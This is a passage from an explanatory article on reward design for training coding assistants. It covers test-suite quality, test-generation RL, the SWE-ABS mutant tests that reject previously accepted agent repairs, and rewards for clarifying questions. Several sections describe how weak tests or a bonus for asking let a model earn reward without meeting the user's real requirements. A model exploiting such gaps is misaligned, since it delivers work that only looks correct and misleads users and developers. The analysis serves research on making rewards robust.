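| CodeContests+, chosen for variety | All-or-nothing | 66.9% |
| With new tests, not chosen for variety | All-or-nothing | 66.8% |
| With new tests, chosen for variety | All-or-nothing | 67.8% |
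| With new tests, chosen for variety | Some partial credit | 68.4% |

Choosing a more varied set from the existing tests raised the score by 1.5 points. The scores have no uncertainty ranges, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The reward includes partial credit because some of the new tests are wrong. The checking program rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but manual inspection found that about 10% of those it accepted were still invalid. In one problem, the task is to find the lengths of a tree's edges, all of which must be at least 1, yet an accepted test had some lengths of 0 in its expected output. If invalid tests were spread evenly, about 98% of suites of 40 would contain at least one. Correct programs can still pass some invalid tests by giving the same output as the reference, but they will fail others and lose the reward. Partial credit raised the score by 1.2 points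 without the checking program, about twice as much as with it.

The partial credit is small. A program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share it passes. In the earlier example of eight programs, ordinary fractional credit reinforced the three that counted refunds and passed nine tests out of ten. Under this reward, those three earn 0.09 each and have an advantage of −0.62, so training no longer reinforces them, while the three correct programs have an advantage of +1.28.

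RobustTests can miss untested requirements, though, because it assumes that any program that passes all the existing tests is correct and discards it. The shop function that counts refunds passes all ten of its tests, so the method would never write a new test to expose its mistake. A test written to expose some other mistake might catch it by luck.

### Training a model to write tests

A useful test must be valid, meaning that correct code passes it, and it must make some wrong program fail. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained models to meet these two conditions one after the other. The same model solves programming problems and writes tests, and it must predict each test's expected output itself.

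In the first stage, a test gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution produces the test's predicted output and the test isn't copied from the problem's examples, so even a very easy test can qualify. In the second stage, the model receives one of its own recent wrong programs, and a test gets a reward of 1 only if the reference solution passes and that program fails. When Xu and colleagues used the second reward from the start, the model got almost no reward for many steps, so they switched to it only once about 75% of the model's tests were valid.

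Only the dataset's own tests, not the generated ones, are used to grade the model's programs during training, so any improvement in its code has to come from practice at writing tests. This table shows success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the last column, the model wrote 32 programs for each problem and one test for each program, and the program that passed the most tests was submitted.

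| Training | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, best of 32 by its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing code only | 18.5% | 21.1% |
| Writing tests only | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Both | 20.6% | 27.5% |

Training on both tasks improved the code by about two points over training on code alone for the same number of steps. The larger benefit came in choosing among finished programs, which raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on both tasks from 37.0% to 48.8%.

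Xu and colleagues also derive a limit on how often this selection goes wrong. Let α be the share of tests that are invalid. For each wrong program, consider the share of tests that it fails and the reference passes, and let δ be the smallest of these shares. With N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests,

probability of choosing a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

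provided δ is larger than α. The first stage of training is meant to lower α and the second to raise δ. The limit is loose at the sizes they used, since with 32 programs and 32 tests it says nothing unless δ − α exceeds about 0.46. But it does show what a missing requirement does. If no test includes a refunded order, δ is 0 for the program that counts refunds, and more tests of the same kind don't help.

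The first stage could make such gaps worse. The shop manager's opening request doesn't specify whether refunds count, so a model that has read only that request may predict the wrong average for a test with a refunded order and receive no reward. A test with only paid orders avoids this risk, so training would teach the model to leave refunds out of its tests. RobustTests avoids this problem by taking the expected output from the correct solution. But both methods define a wrong program as one that fails an existing test, so neither would target the program that counts refunds.

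### Deciding whether the test or the program is wrong

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, wanted to train models to write faster programs, but they first had to improve the tests. They used contest problems from CodeContests with many human solutions already labelled correct or incorrect. This let them measure both kinds of error each time they added tests:

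| Problem | Incorrect solutions accepted | "Correct" solutions accepted | What inspection suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 20.28% → 3.00% | 100% → 80.52% | The old tests missed many subtleties |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.67% | Some "correct" solutions had real bugs |
| 67 | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% | The new inputs were too slow for correct code |
| 97 | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% | A new input broke the problem's rules |

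The new tests caught more wrong programs, but on problem 77 they also rejected 30 of the 154 solutions that were labelled correct and had passed the old tests. Some of the 30 may have been wrong, since neither the label nor the old tests guaranteed correctness. On problem 67, by contrast, nearly all such rejected solutions were probably correct.

Chambon and colleagues settle such cases with fixed rules. A model writes programs that generate inputs, and they accept a batch of 15 inputs only if at least two trusted human solutions agree on every output. They then drop a new test if more than 20% of the correct solutions run out of time on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different answer. They limit how many tests they can drop from one problem, so they can't repair a suite by deleting most of its tests.

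After that, Chambon and colleagues trust the tests over the labels, and remove any solution labelled correct that still fails. They keep a problem only if at least five correct solutions remain, no more than 25% have been removed, and no more than 5% of the incorrect solutions pass. Problem 77 lost 19.48% of its correct solutions, so it stayed. They chose these cut-offs by judgement after studying cases by hand. Stricter ones would have removed difficult problems like problem 77, where better tests matter most.

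In a random sample of 257 problems with new tests, the average share of incorrect solutions accepted fell from 8.27% to 2.11% before any of this filtering. The share of "correct" solutions accepted fell from 99.99% to 89.98%.

The effect on trained models was mixed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 43.5% of 302 held-out problems after training with the original tests and 46.9% after training with the enriched ones, which also included large inputs. This difference is bigger than the variation between repeated runs. But on LiveCodeBench, the enriched tests gave slightly lower scores than the original ones for all three models that Chambon and colleagues trained (42.1% against 44.2%, 51.9% against 52.7%, and 55.2% against 56.4%). These losses are within the uncertainty from having only a few hundred problems. The held-out problems had the same kind of new tests as the training problems,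 so part of the gain on them may come from learning what those tests check.

### Tests that copy the reference

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) directly targets wrong programs that pass the tests. It uses SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks in which an agent receives an issue and changes the code. A model first writes tests for the code affected by the official fix. It then writes mutants of the fix that are wrong but pass the existing tests, followed by tests that reject them. Extra line coverage raised the number of tasks on which at least one accepted repair failed from 190 to 198, and the mutant step, which RobustTests lacks, raised it to 251.

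The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 previously passing repairs by 30 leading agents. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

But some of the new tests required details of the official fix that the issue didn't require. One issue concerned pytest, a Python testing tool, which crashed under certain settings when it tried to display a parameter made of raw bytes. The official fix converts the parameter to text safely and shortens it to 42 characters. Nobody had asked for a limit, and the conversion function's usual limit is 240. A new test required the displayed text to be at most 42 characters, so it would reject a fix that stopped the crash but showed more of the parameter.

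Yu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by telling the model to find tests tied too closely to the official fix and loosen them. Some mutants also turned out to be correct, so when at least two of three model judgements found a mutant equivalent to the official fix, the model relaxed any test that rejected it. A manual check of all 500 tasks still found overly strict tests in 53, which the researchers then corrected by hand. With those 53 tasks left out, the new tests still rejected 1,683 repairs (15%), so most of the result doesn't depend on the corrections.

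*BackendForge*, whose tasks ask for complete web services, relies on its reviewing agent to reject tests that add requirements to the specification. For example, when a client asks to delete something that doesn't exist, some services report an error (code 404) and others report success (code 204). If the specification doesn't state which code to return, the reviewer should reject any test that accepts only one of them.

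After writing 7,250 basic tests, the designers looked for harder ones. A new test went to the reviewer only if the current reference service failed it. If the reviewer found support for the test in the specification, another agent repaired the reference. This search added 640 tests and lowered the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 55.4% to 28.6%.

This procedure would throw out the shop's refund test even if the opening request mentioned refunds, because the reference handles refunds correctly, so the test exposes no fault in it. A reviewer for collaborative tasks would need to see the withheld requirements and the simulated user's answers as well as the request.

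That broader rule brings back the 42-character problem in a different form. If the assistant asked how long the displayed text could be, a simulated user reading the reference would answer "42 characters". The test would then be fair in that the assistant could find out the limit by asking. But the number was probably an incidental choice by the programmer, and training on many such tests would teach assistants to ask about details that no user cares about.

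### Rewarding the questions

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewarded questions for their content. They also used SWE-Bench Verified, and had GPT-5 rewrite the issues to leave out certain kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour. When an agent could not ask questions, its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full issues to 23.7% with the shortened ones.

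To estimate which information mattered most, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information present. They measured how much each kind contributed to the predictions using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds in combination with the others. Error information scored highest at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, then details of the software version and environment. Expected behaviour scored lower, at 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

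They also studied which questions a user could answer. A question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can observe, such as the text of an error, rather than the program's internal state.

The rewards for training CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only asks questions, are based on these findings. CLARITI earns more for questions that are relevant to success, are answerable, differ from one another, and don't repeat what the issue already says. It asks all its questions at the start, GPT-5 answers them as the user, and a separate coding agent then repairs the code. With CLARITI's questions, the agent solved 36.8% of the tasks, which is 88% of what it achieved with the full issues. It did about as well with GPT-5's questions, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 per task on average, while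 CLARITI asked 3.0.

Because the coding agent stayed the same, the improvement can't come from better guesses about what the tests expect. This is an advantage over ColBench, where one model learns both to ask and to write code.

A reward for questions can also encourage useless ones, because a request can omit information that the user has but the program doesn't need. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the extra answers gave the coding agent unhelpful information. Weighting questions by relevance is meant to prevent this.

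However, the weights depend on tests, because they measure how strongly each kind of information is associated with passing. On the same 500 tasks, the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected about a fifth of the accepted repairs. If code can pass while ignoring a certain kind of requirement, questions about that requirement will look unimportant and receive little reward. The shop's refund rule falls under expected behaviour, which had one of the lower scores. Gaps in the tests may not explain that score, but a developer who copied this method with a sparse test suite could build the gaps into the reward for asking.

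A bonus for asking also doesn't depend on what the assistant does with the answer. The next table uses made-up rewards for the shop's function, with a 0.05 bonus for asking about refunds (the same size as PPP's) and no penalty for long conversations.

| What the assistant does | Ten tests | Ten tests and bonus | Refund test added | Refund test and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then leaves refunds out | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
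| Asks, then counts refunds anyway | 1 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Never asks, counts refunds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never asks, leaves refunds out by luck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the bonus alone, an assistant earns the same reward whether or not it follows the manager's answer. The refund test alone does reward following the answer, but an assistant that never asks and always counts refunds has no successes to learn from. When the two are combined, the bonus encourages the assistant to ask, and the test rewards it for using the answer.

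As with the penalty for asking, a bonus of 0.001 would affect GRPO training as strongly as one of 0.05 when every program in a group passes, even if the question was useless. Choosing which questions earn the bonus therefore needs more care than choosing its size.

### One test per withheld requirement

The designer of a collaborative task knows what the opening request leaves out and can use that knowledge to write the missing tests. The following procedure combines parts of the methods above, and nobody appears to have trained an assistant with it.

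1. List every requirement withheld from the request, and check that the simulated user states it when asked.
2. For each one, make a mutant of the reference solution that violates that requirement and no other.
3. Run the reference and the mutant on many inputs, and keep an input for which their outputs differ. The reference's output becomes the expected one.
4. Run several other correct programs on the new test, and look into any that fail.

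For the refund rule, the mutant is the reference without its filter, which is the same wrong program as before. With that program named `counts_refunds`, a short search finds the inputs that can become tests:

```python
useful = [x for x in inputs
          if average_order_value(x) != counts_refunds(x)]
```

The earlier input with a refunded order of 30 doesn't qualify, because both functions return 30. The one with a refunded order of 90 qualifies, because the functions return 30 and 50. That input also catches the program that drops refunded totals but divides by the number of all orders. If the inputs contain only paid orders, the list `useful` is empty, so the designer finds out before training starts that the refund rule is untested.

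This test raises c for the refund rule from 0 to nearly 1. In the earlier calculation, where each question carries a penalty of 0.05, asking about refunds would then raise expected reward by about 0.28 instead of lowering it by 0.05.

One test per requirement can still miss mistakes in how requirements combine. Suppose an assistant asks about both refunds and empty lists, but its program checks for an empty list *before* it removes the refunded orders. The program passes a test for each rule but crashes with a division by zero when every order has been refunded. Keeping several varied inputs for each mutant, as RobustTests does when it selects tests by group, would make missing such mistakes less likely. An input with only refunded orders would qualify, since the reference returns 0 and the mutant doesn't.

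The mutant can also serve as the reference solution for another manager, one who wants refunds counted. A designer could include both versions in training with the same opening request, so that any fixed guess is right only half the time and the assistant can do well on both only by asking. The assistant might then learn to ask about refunds even when a user's earlier messages make the answer obvious, so some tasks should state the rule outright.

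The procedure can't help with requirements that nobody listed. If the manager also wants cancelled orders left out, but that requirement is in neither the list nor the reference, the expected outputs will be wrong and every check will still succeed. Making a mutant of every line in the reference would find requirements that are in the code but missing from the list. It would also find incidental choices like the 42-character limit, and a person would have to separate the two.

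A slow program can give the same outputs as a fast one, so a test of speed has to use large inputs and measure running time. Chambon and colleagues found that programs took only 0.088 seconds on average on the original contest tests, so ordinary fluctuations in timing could hide the difference between good and bad solutions. When they reran unchanged code on the machines that were also doing the training, its rank among human solutions shifted by 41 percentage points on average, so they had to move the timing to separate machines.

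Readability doesn't affect a program's output. If the manager wants short functions with clear names, no test input can distinguish a program that complies from one that doesn't. A model would have to judge the code, and its mistakes would make the reward less accurate.
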